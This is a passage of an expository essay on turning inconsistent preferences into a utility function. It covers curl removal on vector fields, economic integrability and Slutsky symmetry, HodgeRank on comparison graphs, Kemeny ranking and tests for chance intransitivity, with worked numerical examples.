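Curl measures the same disagreement on a tiny scale. Let P and Q be the field's two components. Chiappori and Ekeland (1996), in *Exterior Differential Calculus and Aggregation Theory*, compare two routes between opposite corners of a tiny rectangle with sides δx and δy. The total for going right and then up exceeds the total for going up and then right by about

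(∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y) δx δy.

The expression in brackets is the curl, which is zero everywhere if the field is a gradient. A stick drifting in flowing water turns only where there is curl.

### Alice's four cars

Aird illustrates cyclic preferences with a car buyer who is also called Alice. She prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. He places the cars on a plane, with weight on one axis and a consumer rating of sportiness on the other, and draws an arrow from each car to the one Alice prefers to it. He then draws a field of arrows across the plane that roughly fits these four and uses it to predict her other preferences. For example, if Alice had a 2,000-pound car with a sportiness of 55, she would want a heavier and sportier one. If she had a 6,000-pound car with the same sportiness, she would want a heavier and less sporty one.

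This field has curl, so it has no utility function. By Helmholtz's theorem, any smooth field in three dimensions that fades quickly enough with distance is the sum of a field with no curl and a field with no divergence, where divergence measures how much the arrows spread out from a point. Aird proposes splitting the field this way, keeping the curl-free part and calculating a utility function from it.

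Aird had not implemented this, and he had no method for fitting a field to data beyond an analogy with drawing a regression line. He chose most of the equations behind his pictures by trial and error. He acknowledges that many other fields would fit Alice's preferences and give different predictions. Her four preferences have directions but no strengths, so whoever draws the field has to choose the lengths of the arrows, which affect the result. Aird asked his readers whether the method would work in more than three dimensions and whether curl corresponds to intransitivity. Linda Linsefors, who had independently thought of a similar model, disagreed with him about how to use it.

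### Finding the closest utility function

Aird wanted to change the agent's preferences as little as possible. One way to make this precise is to choose the u that minimises the total squared distance between the field and a gradient,

∫ |F − ∇u|²,

over all the states in some region. A reader proposed this in a comment on Aird's post, for curved spaces and any number of dimensions.

The solution follows from a short argument. Let R = F − ∇u be the part of the field that u fails to explain. If u is the best choice, adding a small multiple ε of any other function h can't reduce the total. To first order, the addition changes the total by −2ε ∫ R·∇h, so this integral has to be zero for every h. Integration by parts turns that requirement into

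(the integral of h R·n around the boundary) − (the integral of h div R over the region) = 0,

where n is an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the region and div R is the divergence of R. Because h can be anything, R must have no divergence inside the region and must not cross the boundary. For u, this means

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = div F inside the region, and

the outward slope of u = F·n on the boundary.

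The upper line is Poisson's equation, which *Macroscopic network circulation for planar graphs* (2020) also uses to find a potential. Together with the boundary condition, it determines u up to a constant if the region is in one piece. *Discovering Hidden Physics Behind Transport Dynamics* (2020) states the corresponding theorem that a smooth field on a bounded region splits in only one way into a gradient and a divergence-free part that doesn't cross the boundary.

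Take the field F = (−x − wy, −y + wx) on a disc centred on the origin. The agent wants to move towards the centre and also around it, and w sets how strongly it wants to circle. The curl is w − (−w) = 2w and the divergence is −2. The function u = −(x² + y²)/2 satisfies both conditions. Subtracting its gradient from F leaves the rotation (−wy, wx), which is tangent to the edge of the disc. The recovered utility therefore does not depend on w.

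The two parts are at right angles on average, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole field. In this example, the gradient accounts for 1/(1 + w²) of the total, which is all of it when w is 0, half when w is 1, and about 1% when w is 10. A researcher who reports only the utility function would describe all three agents identically, although the last one cares much less about reaching the centre than about going around it. The Bradley–Terry fit also fails to show cycles, because it depends only on how often each option wins.

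The recovered utility at least predicts where this agent would end up. If the agent followed its arrows, it would spiral into the centre, and its recovered utility would rise all the way. *Application of Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition to the study of certain vector fields* (2019) warns that a potential may not reflect the behaviour of the original field, though it preserves much more of that behaviour when the field's two parts are perpendicular at every point, as they are here.

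When they aren't, the utility function can be badly misleading. Suppose F = (1 − 2y, 2x) on a disc of radius 2 around the origin. The closest utility function is u = x, which implies that the agent wants to go right. But at (0, 1) the agent's arrow is (−1, 0), which points left. The whole field is a rotation around the point (0, ½), so an agent that starts near that point and follows the arrows would circle it forever, returning to the same value of u after each lap.

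### Boundaries and holes

The same agent would get a different utility function if the researcher chose a different set of states. On a disc centred on (0, ½), the agent's arrows run parallel to the edge, and the closest utility function is flat. The preference for going right appears only because the other disc is not centred on that point. A researcher therefore has to decide which states to include before removing curl, and the agent's preferences don't determine this choice.

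The split also depends on the boundary condition. A field that points right with the same strength everywhere, (1, 0), has neither curl nor divergence, so either part of the split could contain it. Minimising the squared distance assigns it all to the gradient, with u = x. But if the researcher required utility to be constant along the boundary, the gradient part would be zero and the whole field would count as cyclic, even though its arrows run in straight lines. *Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems* (2012) states more generally that the split isn't unique without a boundary condition, and that the divergence-free part need not consist of closed loops.

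The form of Helmholtz's theorem that Aird quotes avoids this problem by requiring the field to fade with distance. A constant field does not fade, and the preferences of someone who always wants more wealth and security might not either, so Aird's first example may need a bounded region and a boundary condition.

Removing curl can also leave a cycle behind. Imagine a walker on a wide path around a lake who, wherever she is, would rather be a little farther anticlockwise. Her field could be

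F = (−y/(x² + y²), x/(x² + y²)),

with the lake around the origin. The curl is zero at every point on the path, so no small loop reveals any inconsistency. But a full lap adds up to 2π instead of zero, so she has no utility function. Chiappori and Ekeland note that the theorem which turns a curl-free field into a gradient requires a space without holes, and the lake is a hole.

Minimising the squared distance still gives a sensible answer. The walker's arrows run parallel to both shores of a ring-shaped path and have no divergence, so the method assigns the whole field to the cyclic part and makes her utility flat. Fields with neither curl nor divergence are called harmonic. The walker's field has no utility function, although some harmonic fields, such as the constant field, do. Keeping the closest gradient is therefore safer than removing the curl.

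### Changing the units

Weight and sportiness have no common unit, so the length of a diagonal arrow on Alice's plane depends on whether the weight is in pounds or tonnes. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018), which a reader recommended to Aird, similarly splits the directions in which players want to change their strategies. It explains that a gradient is a list of rates, such as utility per pound, rather than an arrow, and that turning it into an arrow requires a rule for comparing distances along different axes. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) repeats the point.

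The choice of rule can change which state comes out best. Return to the spiralling agent with w = 2, and measure x in units half as large. The strength of preference per unit of x halves, so errors in that direction count for only a quarter as much in the squared distance. For the same states, and written in the original units, the closest utility function is now

u = −(x² + y²)/2 + 1.2xy.

Along the diagonal y = x, this equals 0.2x², so utility rises away from the centre. The centre was the best state before the change of units, and now the best states are two opposite points on the edge of the disc.

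The problem is worse if we read the arrows as the moves the agent wants to make rather than as strengths per unit. The field (y, x) has no curl because it is the gradient of xy. If we measure x in units half the size, so that X = 2x, each horizontal move spans twice as many units and the field becomes (2y, X/2). Its curl is ½ − 2 = −1.5, so changing the unit has created an apparent inconsistency.

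### Curl without intransitivity

Aird asks whether curl corresponds to intransitivity, and it does not. In the field F = (eˣ, eˣ), every arrow points diagonally up and to the right, so the agent always wants to increase x + y, and that sum ranks all the states without a cycle. Yet the curl is eˣ, which is never zero, because the agent's preferences get stronger as x rises.

Curl removal would try to repair these preferences and could damage them. The field (2 + x, 2 + x) on a disc of radius 1 is easier to calculate. It also points towards higher x + y everywhere, but the closest gradient belongs to

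u = (x + y)(2 + x/2).

The agent prefers (0, 0.65) to (0.6, 0) because 0.65 is more than 0.6. The recovered utility is 1.3 for the first state and 1.38 for the second, which reverses a preference that was never part of a cycle.

Whether the curl is harmless depends on what the lengths of the arrows measure. Suppose the arrows of (eˣ, eˣ) show how many dollars the agent would pay for each extra unit. She would pay $2.72 for a unit of y when x is 1, but sell it for $1 when x is 0. A trader can sell her a unit of y when x is 1, buy a unit of x from her, buy back the y for $1 and then sell her the x again. The two trades in x cancel out, so she ends up with the same x and y but $1.72 less. Her preferences are consistent when the options include only x and y, but cyclic when they also include money.

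A general test separates the two cases. A ranking needs only the directions of the arrows, so it is enough for the field to be a gradient multiplied by some positive number that can vary from state to state, F = λ∇V. The curl of such a field is perpendicular to the field itself, so in three dimensions

F·curl F = 0.

Chiappori and Ekeland use a theorem of Pfaff to show that the converse holds, at least near any state where the field isn't zero. With money as a third axis, the agent's field is (eˣ, eˣ, 1) and its curl is (0, 0, eˣ). Their dot product is eˣ, so she fails the test.

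A field in a plane always passes the test because its curl is perpendicular to the plane, and therefore to every arrow. In any small patch where no arrow has zero length, a researcher can draw curves at right angles to the arrows and number them so that the numbers increase in the direction the arrows point. The agent is indifferent between states on the same curve, and the numbers give a utility function.

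However, the patches don't always fit together. The spiralling agent's indifference curves are also spirals. With w = 0.1, a curve that goes once around the centre ends in the same direction from the centre as it started, but at just over half the distance. The agent is indifferent to each tiny step along the curve, but prefers the inner state to the outer one when moving straight between them. Its preferences are therefore cyclic, although its curl is only 0.2. By comparison, (eˣ, eˣ) has much more curl over most of the plane but no cycle.

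Demand can fail the test even if nobody has made a mistake. Chiappori and Ekeland also consider a household of two people, each with a consistent utility function, who choose so that neither could be made better off without making the other worse off. The household's demand is then a combination of two gradients rather than a multiple of one. With fewer than five goods, demand always passes the corresponding test, so a researcher who observes only a few goods can't rule out that an apparently irrational shopper is two people with consistent utility functions.

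### Integrability in economics

Economists had studied this mathematics long before Aird's post. In what they call the integrability problem, they know how much of each good a shopper buys at every combination of prices and income, and they want to find out whether a utility function could have produced her purchases. The prices at which she would buy a given basket form the arrow at that basket. If she maximises utility, the arrow is perpendicular to the surface of baskets she likes equally well. Doubling all prices and her income doesn't change what she buys, so the arrow's length is arbitrary and the test for rankings applies.

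Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, shows how to recover the utility function when there is one. Suppose a shopper always spends 40% of her income m on good x, which costs p, and the rest on good y, which costs 1. Let μ(p) be the income that keeps her equally well off as p changes. If p rises by a penny, she needs about a penny for each unit of x she buys, so

dμ/dp = 0.4μ/p.

The solution is μ = Kp^0.4, where K is larger when she is better off, so K = m/p^0.4 measures her utility at any price p and income m. We can infer p and m from her purchases, and substituting them into K gives a utility function proportional to x^0.4 y^0.6.

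With two goods, there is only one relative price and one such equation. With three, there are two equations, and they may disagree. Whether they do depends on the Slutsky matrix, whose entry for goods i and j is

∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

Entry (i, j) of the Slutsky matrix is the change in a consumer's purchases of good i when the price of good j rises slightly and she receives just enough money to afford her old basket. The equations for recovering her utility from her demand are consistent if this matrix is symmetric. Symmetry means that a small compensated rise in the price of bread changes her purchases of butter by as much as an equal compensated rise in the price of butter changes her purchases of bread.

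A symmetric Slutsky matrix isn't enough to show that a shopper maximizes utility. *Slutsky Matrix Symmetry* (2022) describes a demand function, studied earlier by Aguiar and Serrano, in which a shopper buys two goods in proportion to their prices. With 10 to spend, she buys 4 and 2 units when the prices are 2 and 1, and 2 and 4 units when the prices are swapped. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8, so she violates the weak axiom, like the shopper who bought more apples when they were more expensive. But her Slutsky matrix is symmetric. Her price arrows fit the utility function x² + y², but she always picks the worst basket, by that function, that uses up her budget. To exclude such cases, the theorem by Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa that Border presents also requires the matrix to be negative semidefinite, so that compensated price rises never increase purchases of the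 goods concerned.

### Ville cycles

Jean Ville interpreted symmetry in terms of cycles. In a Ville cycle, a shopper's basket changes smoothly and returns to where it began, even though the change at every moment has positive value at current prices, so she seems to get steadily richer. According to *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*, economists largely ignored Ville's one-page proof of integrability, which came before Hendrik Houthakker's better-known work.

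Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, proved that a demand function has no Ville cycles exactly when its Slutsky matrix is symmetric. They also showed that a demand function without these cycles can still violate even the weak axiom, as the shopper with the proportional purchases illustrates. Jerison and Jerison (1993), in *Approximately Rational Consumer Demand*, showed that the degree of asymmetry limits how fast real income can rise all the way around a loop and helps to bound the distance to the nearest rational demand function.

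Aguiar and Serrano object that a smooth path has no revealed-preference content, because the shopper never rejects one definite basket for another. They replace Ville's condition with one about compensation. Suppose two price changes can happen in either order, like the two routes around Chiappori and Ekeland's tiny rectangle, and the shopper can always just afford her original basket. Her Slutsky matrix is symmetric if she never needs extra money to accept one order instead of the other.

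### Measuring the distance from rational demand

Aguiar and Serrano (2017), in *Slutsky matrix norms*, look for the smallest correction that would give an observed Slutsky matrix all the properties of a rational one. They measure size by the Frobenius norm, which for a single matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The correction has three steps:

1. Average the matrix with its mirror image, which makes it symmetric. The discarded part measures the shopper's inattention to changes in purchasing power.
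2. Adjust the result so that a compensated rise of all prices in proportion has no effect. The adjustment measures money illusion.
3. Remove any remaining tendency to buy more of what has become dearer, which measures violations of the weak axiom.

The squared sizes of the three corrections add up to the squared size of the total correction. The averaging step is the closest counterpart to curl removal, since curl is also the difference between a matrix of rates of change and its transpose. But curl removal has nothing like the last step, which rules out shoppers who pick the worst basket.

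An earlier version, *Slutsky Matrix Norms and the Size of Bounded Rationality* (2014), applies the method to Xavier Gabaix's model of an inattentive shopper. Suppose she would spend half her income on each of two goods, but doesn't notice changes in the price of good 2. If both prices are 1 and her income is 4, the compensated effects of price rises are as follows.

| Effect on purchases | If she paid attention | As she behaves | Closest rational matrix |
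|---|---|---|---|
| Price 1 on good 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Price 1 on good 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Price 2 on good 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Price 2 on good 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The squared distance from her behaviour to the closest rational matrix is 1, half of it from asymmetry and half from money illusion. The squared distance to the matrix she would have if she paid attention is 2. The smallest correction therefore produces a different shopper, who notices both prices but responds to each only half as strongly, instead of removing her bias. Anyone who treats the closest consistent preferences as what the agent wanted all along assumes that errors are small by this measure.

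Aguiar and Serrano also consider someone who spreads her spending over three periods, discounts the future hyperbolically, and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. They use a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of every future period by an extra factor β on top of ordinary discounting. For a range of prices and incomes, her demand violates only symmetry. In one numerical example with typical discounting estimates, its distance from rationality is 0.074.

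With logarithmic utility, the distance falls to zero. Aguiar and Serrano's formulas imply that she still departs from her plan, although they say she keeps to it. With β = 0.7 and an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 per period, she plans to spend about 29% of her wealth in the second period and 26% in the third, but actually spends 33% and 21%. The distance is zero because the shares she actually spends are the same at all prices, as they would be if she were maximizing an ordinary utility function. Her choices are therefore consistent with one another even though, like the smoker who wants to quit, she doesn't do what she intended.

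The size of the correction depends on the units of the goods, just as curl removal depends on the scales of the axes. Dividing the correction by the norm of the shopper's whole matrix removes the overall scale, but measuring only one good in a smaller unit can still change the ratio. Multiplying each entry by the two prices involved works better because it puts every entry in dollars, but the last step then has no simple formula. This method can't be used on Alice's plane unless someone assigns a price to sportiness.

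Grouping affects the measured inconsistency, as scaling does. Jerison and Jerison show in *Commodity Aggregation and Slutsky Asymmetry* that combining several goods into one category can either increase the inconsistency or eliminate it. A plane that describes cars only by weight and sportiness also groups many different cars together, so the curl in Alice's preferences might come from something the axes omit, such as safety or cost.

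All these methods require the agent's choice at every point in a continuous range, which no record of choices contains. *Classifying bounded rationality in limited data sets* (Aguiar and Serrano, 2018) adapts their classification to a finite list of purchases. It relates each kind of violation to the length of the cycles in the data, and asymmetry corresponds to cycles of at least three baskets. The canteen employee's choices contain a cycle of three, but the lunches have neither prices nor positions on a plane, so splitting those preferences requires a version of curl removal that works directly on pairs of options.

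## Curl removal on a finite set of options

HodgeRank removes the curl from a list of comparisons, as Aird hoped to do for a vector field on a plane. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* to rank films, web pages and online sellers from large, incomplete sets of ratings. It also works on small sets of options, such as three canteen lunches.

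### Preferences as flows

The agent's comparisons form a graph in which each option is a point and an edge joins any two options the agent has compared. Each edge has a number Y(i, j) that measures how strongly the agent prefers i to j. The number is negative if the agent prefers j, and Y(j, i) equals −Y(i, j). These numbers make up an edge flow, the finite counterpart of Aird's preference vector field.

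If the agent has a utility function u such that the strength Y(i, j) equals u(i) − u(j) on every edge, the flow is a gradient flow. For any three options i, j and k that the agent has compared with one another, the curl is the sum around the triangle, Y(i, j) + Y(j, k) + Y(k, i). The curl of a gradient flow is zero because each utility appears in this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

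Most flows are not gradients, so HodgeRank looks for the utility function that minimises

Σ w(i, j) [u(i) − u(j) − Y(i, j)]²

over all the compared pairs, where the weight w(i, j) is the number of times the agent compared i with j. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one utility makes no difference to the total. This gives one equation for each option i:

Σ w(i, j) [u(i) − u(j)] = Σ w(i, j) Y(i, j),

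where both sums run over the options j that the agent compared with i. These equations are the finite version of Poisson's equation. They determine the utilities up to a constant, provided that a chain of comparisons links every option to every other.

The rest of the flow is the cyclic part. By the same equations, its weighted total at each option is zero, so any option that gains in some comparisons loses equally in others. The two parts are at right angles, as they were on the plane, so their weighted sums of squares add up to that of the whole flow. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to check the ranking. If it is large, they see no reason to think the ranking is more informative about the data than the cycles.

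The solution is very simple when the agent has compared every pair equally often. If we choose the constant so that the n utilities add up to zero, the equations reduce to

u(i) = (1/n) Σ Y(i, j).

An option's utility is then its average flow against all the options, including a flow of zero against itself. This is essentially the election rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

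### Splitting the canteen choices

We can measure the strength of each of the canteen employee's preferences by its log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry model does. A nine-to-one split gives ln 9, or 2.20, and a six-to-four split gives 0.41. Lunch A has a flow of 2.20 against B and −0.41 against C. Its utility is the sum of these flows divided by the number of lunches, which is 1.79/3, or 0.60. The same calculation gives −0.60 for lunch B and 0 for lunch C.

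| Pair | Observed flow | Gradient part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The curl is 3.01, and HodgeRank assigns a third of it to each pair. The squared flows add up to 5.16, and the cyclic part contributes 3.02 of that, or about 58%.

The ranking is A, C, B, as in the Bradley–Terry fit, but the utilities are farther apart than that model's 0.42, 0 and −0.42. Unlike the Bradley–Terry utilities, these depend on more than each lunch's total wins. If A instead beat B seven times, C beat B six times and A beat C six times, the totals would be the same, but HodgeRank would give utilities of 0.42, 0 and −0.42 and almost no cyclic part.

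The 58% depends on how we measure strength. If we subtract the proportions instead (90% minus 10% for A over B), the flows are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the cyclic share rises to 67%. On that scale, the utilities again depend only on total wins. Log-odds become infinite if the agent always chooses the same option from a pair, so a researcher has to adjust the counts before calculating them.

The number of times the canteen offers each pair also affects the inferred utilities. Suppose it offers A and B forty times instead of ten, and the employee chooses A in the same proportion. The utilities become 0.93, 0 and −0.93, even though the employee's preferences have not changed, because the fit gives that pair more weight and so assigns most of the cyclic part to the other two pairs.

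Removing a lunch can even reverse the ranking of the other two. With all three lunches on the menu, C ranks above B. If the canteen drops A and the ten choices between B and C stay the same, B ranks above C. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Borda's count has this defect. The closest utility function on a plane similarly changes with the region.

The equal split of the curl among the three pairs comes from squaring the errors, which penalises one large correction more than three small ones with the same total. Nothing in the record requires it either. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute errors, which reduces the influence of a few extreme comparisons. In the canteen example, that sum is the same however the 3.01 is divided among the three pairs. Taking all of it from one pair gives the same ranking as attributing the cycle to a context effect in that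 comparison, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of how to divide the curl.

### Cycles outside triangles

Alice, Aird's car buyer, preferred car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If she has not compared A with C or B with D, her comparisons form no triangles, so her preferences have no curl even though they form a cycle. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of flow harmonic. The cycle runs around a gap in the comparisons, much as the walker's path ran around the lake.

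HodgeRank also handles this case. If all four of Alice's preferences have a strength of 1, each car gains 1 and loses 1, so all four get the same utility. But Aird's field would probably give them different utilities, because he had to fill in the rest of the plane.

Now suppose Alice also compares A with C and prefers A by 1. This comparison splits the loop into two triangles, A-B-C and A-C-D, so the harmonic part disappears. A's utility rises to 0.25 and C's falls to −0.25, while B and D stay at zero. The gradient part accounts for 10% of the squared flow and the curl part for the other 90%.

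Jiang and colleagues interpret curl flow as local inconsistency and harmonic flow as global inconsistency. For example, diners might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency would then be in small cycles within each group. They suggest that when curl flow dominates and harmonic flow is small, the ranking is roughly reliable for options ranked far apart but not for those ranked close together.

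When the agent has compared every pair, the harmonic part is always zero, and even a cycle that runs through the best and worst options counts as curl flow. The absence of a harmonic part is then no evidence that even the coarse ranking is reliable, so a researcher has to look at the size of the curl in particular triangles.

Separating the two kinds of cycle can also take far more computation than finding the utilities, which takes time that grows at most with the cube of the number of options. Separating the curl flow requires equations for every triangle, and 100 options that have all been compared with each other form 161,700 triangles. In the worst case, the time this separation takes grows with the ninth power of the number of options.

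### Films and currencies

Jiang and colleagues tested HodgeRank on ratings that Netflix customers gave between 1998 and 2005. Average ratings of some films drifted up or down over the years, which makes it unfair to compare a film rated mostly early with one rated mostly late. They therefore compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. They chose six films that had ratings in all 74 months and whose averages had drifted noticeably.

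The utilities below come from flows between pairs of films, where each flow is the share of customers who preferred one film minus the share who preferred the other. The critics' scores come from an online directory of reviews.

| Film | Critics' score | Customers' average rating | HodgeRank utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shakespeare in Love* | 85 | 3.87 | 0.138 |
| *Witness* | 77 | 3.86 | 0.107 |
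| *October Sky* | 76 | 3.93 | 0.111 |
| *The Waterboy* | 66 | 3.38 | −0.252 |
| *Interview with the Vampire* | 65 | 3.71 | −0.012 |
| *Dune* | 44 | 3.49 | −0.092 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that HodgeRank predicts the critics' ranking better than the average ratings do, but the improvement is slight. The average ratings differ from the critics' ranking on four of the fifteen pairs of films, and HodgeRank differs on three. Customers may also have different tastes from critics.

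They report that the cyclic part made up 0.30 of the squared flow. For the same films, they report 0.77 when they measured strength by rating differences and 1.15 when they used ratios. By their own formula this share can't exceed 1, so at least the 1.15 is wrong, and the 0.30 is hard to trust as well.

They also warn against relying on the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*, because the curl in two triangles containing that pair was large relative to the films' difference in utility. But that difference was only about 0.004, which implies a curl of roughly 0.05. Customers seem to have been almost indifferent between the two films, rather than to have had strongly cyclic preferences.

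Exchange rates were much more consistent. The logarithms of the rates among seven currencies had no curl beyond rounding error, so a trader who changed dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars would have made nothing. The utilities here are the logarithms of the currencies' values.

### Changing the fewest preferences

Kemeny's rule, from voting theory, is the main alternative to Borda's. It picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. On the canteen record it gives the same result as Houtman–Maks deletion, a tie between the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B. HodgeRank's ranking, A, C, B, contradicts two more choices than either of them.

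Jiang and colleagues show that finding a Kemeny order is equivalent to finding a minimum feedback arc set. An arrow represents each majority preference, with the margin as its weight. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and the minimum one has the smallest total weight. The employee's arrows have weights of 8, 2 and 2, so removing either arrow of weight 2 is enough to break the cycle. HodgeRank instead reverses both of these arrows, because the strong preference for A over B separates those two lunches, while C's margins against them cancel and leave it in between.

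If one option wins a majority against every other, Kemeny's rule always ranks it first, but Borda's count may not. Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin proved that the only guaranteed agreement between the two rules is that each ranks the other's best option above the other's worst.

Both rules were designed for groups of voters, but niplav compared similar methods for a single agent whose preferences are arrows without strengths. One method is HodgeRank. The other adds or deletes as few arrows as possible until the arrows form a strict ranking of all the options, and counts reversing an arrow as two changes.

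This is the same as removing a minimum feedback arc set and then filling in the missing arrows. Every strict ranking of n options has the same number of arrows, so the number that must be added depends only on how many were removed. Minimising the removals therefore minimises the total number of changes.

Finding such a ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An exhaustive search over twenty options would check about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. HodgeRank's running time grows as n³, which is 8,000 for twenty options, and sorting the utilities afterwards adds little.

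The nearest ranking is also often not unique. If an agent has no preferences, every ranking is equally near. In earlier notes, niplav (2022) counted the nearest rankings for every possible set of arrows among up to four options.

| Number of options | Average number of nearest rankings | Share of cases with only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.91 | 16% |

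These averages weight every pattern of arrows equally, including those with many missing arrows or with arrows in both directions, so they may overstate the ambiguity for a real agent who has compared most pairs. HodgeRank always returns one set of utilities, partly because it allows ties. For a cycle of three equally strong arrows, minimal editing returns three rankings, while HodgeRank gives all three options the same utility.

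### Which preferences survive the repair

An agent may have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. One might want a repair to leave the consistent subsets alone. niplav formalises this by requiring that, for every consistent subset that can't be made larger without becoming inconsistent, at least one of the rankings a method returns keeps the agent's preferences within that subset.

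Neither method meets this requirement. In small examples, minimal editing preserved more of the consistent subsets on average than HodgeRank. niplav proved that any method that always meets the requirement must sometimes return an enormous number of rankings.

The proof uses a stack of three-option cycles, where the agent prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. A largest consistent subset contains exactly one arrow from each cycle, because two arrows from the same cycle would imply a third that contradicts the cycle. With k cycles, there are 3ᵏ such subsets. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three arrows in each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2ᵏ subsets. Preserving them all requires at least 1.5ᵏ rankings, which is 58 for ten cycles and about 4 × 10¹⁷ for a hundred. A computer can't list that many in a reasonable time, so no fast algorithm can meet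 the requirement by listing its rankings.

The theorem matters less than it may seem to for someone who wants a single utility function, because no single ranking can preserve all three arrows of even one cycle. Any method that produces one ranking will therefore fail to preserve some consistent subsets.

A weaker requirement is that if the agent prefers every option in one group to every option in another, the repaired ranking should place the whole first group above the second. niplav proved that minimal editing always satisfies this, because moving an option back would bring any ranking that mixed the groups closer to the agent's original preferences. For HodgeRank, niplav conjectured it but did not prove it, after checking every case with up to five options and random samples with up to thirteen.

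The conjecture is false. Suppose an agent has compared some of ten dishes, of which four are excellent, four are good, one is fair and one is poor. It prefers each excellent dish to each good one, each good dish to the fair one, and all nine of the others to the poor one. Every preference has a strength of 1, and the agent has made no other comparisons. HodgeRank gives these utilities:

| Dish | Wins minus losses | Utility |
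|---|---|---|
| Each excellent dish | 5 | 1.56 |
| Each good dish | −2 | 0.70 |
| The fair dish | −3 | −0.04 |
| The poor dish | −9 | 0 |

We can check them with the equation for each dish. The fair dish's differences from its five opponents sum to 4 × (−0.04 − 0.70) + (−0.04 − 0) = −3, which is its wins minus its losses. The other three equations also hold. The poor dish ranks above the fair dish even though it lost every comparison, including the one between them.

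This agent's preferences contain no cycle, and the obvious ranking fits all of them. The reversal comes from treating every preference as equally strong, which creates curl without intransitivity, as in some of the fields on a plane. The fair dish has to be well below the good dishes, and those well below the excellent ones, while the poor dish only has to be 1 below the average of the others. If the agent had compared every pair, with one arrow for each, the reversal could not happen. Each option's utility would then be proportional to its wins minus its losses, and that difference would be at least 2 higher for any member of the better group than for any member of the worse group.

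### Gambles

Preferences among gambles are harder to repair. An edge-weighted graph represents the preference between α and β with one number, but an agent's choices among gambles on α and β may not fit any single number. In niplav's example, the agent prefers a 75% chance of α (and otherwise β) to a 25% chance, which implies that α is better, but it also prefers a 30% chance of α to a 70% chance, which implies that β is better.

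A researcher could treat each of these four gambles as a separate option and apply HodgeRank to them. But HodgeRank would not ensure that a gamble's utility equals the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. niplav also considers recording the preference between every pair of gambles, which can represent any inconsistency. However, there are infinitely many gambles, so the record may have no finite description, and niplav found no way to repair the inconsistencies in it.

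### How much of the cyclic part is chance

HodgeRank splits any set of numbers into two parts, even numbers that come from tossing coins. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) applies the same split to tournaments, where the flow from one competitor to another is the log-odds of winning. It starts from a condition on bets. A tournament has no cyclic part exactly when, around every loop of competitors, a bet on a run of wins in one direction is as likely to succeed as a bet on a run in the other. For the employee's observed proportions, the probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.016, about a twentieth of that.

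Older measures of intransitivity use only the direction of each majority. Maurice Kendall's is the number of cyclic triangles, and Patrick Slater's is the smallest number of majorities that must be reversed to remove all cycles. The size of the cyclic part also depends on the strength of each preference and changes smoothly with the probabilities.

Strang and colleagues then ask how cyclic a tournament should be if results depend on traits that the competitors draw at random. The answer depends on the number of competitors n, the number of possible pairings m, and the correlation ρ between how well A does against B and how well A does against C. The expected squared cyclic flow, as a share of the expected total, is

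(1 − 2ρ)(m − n + 1)/m.

The correlation is high when a competitor does about equally well against everyone. At its maximum of one half, there is no cyclic part. The cyclic share rises with the number of pairings.

Setting ρ to zero gives a benchmark for pure noise. If every pair is compared, the cyclic share averages (n − 2)/n, which is a third for three options and 80% for ten. Even random flows among ten options therefore have a gradient part of about 20%, which a researcher could mistake for a weak utility function. With three options and independent, normally distributed flows, about a quarter of random flows are at least as cyclic as the employee's, so the employee's 58% is unremarkable on its own.

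The size of the curl relative to its sampling error is better evidence. With ten choices per pair, the employee's cyclic flow of 1.00 has a standard error of roughly 0.46, so the flow is about two standard errors from zero. This is in line with the 3.7% probability from the Bradley–Terry check.

A statistical model can estimate the gradient and curl parts together, along with their uncertainty. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) models the log-odds for each pair as the sum of a gradient flow, a curl flow and a flow that depends on measured features of the pair. For two lunches in a canteen, one such feature might be which is closer to the till. Because this feature describes the pair rather than a single lunch, it can account for part of a cycle.

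The curl flow has many more free parameters than the utilities (36 versus 9 for ten options). Okahara and colleagues therefore use a horseshoe prior, which pulls most of the cyclic components towards zero but allows a few to be large if the data strongly support them. The model assumes that the agent has a latent preference between the options in every pair, so there is no harmonic part. However, its estimates for pairs that were never compared are extrapolations.

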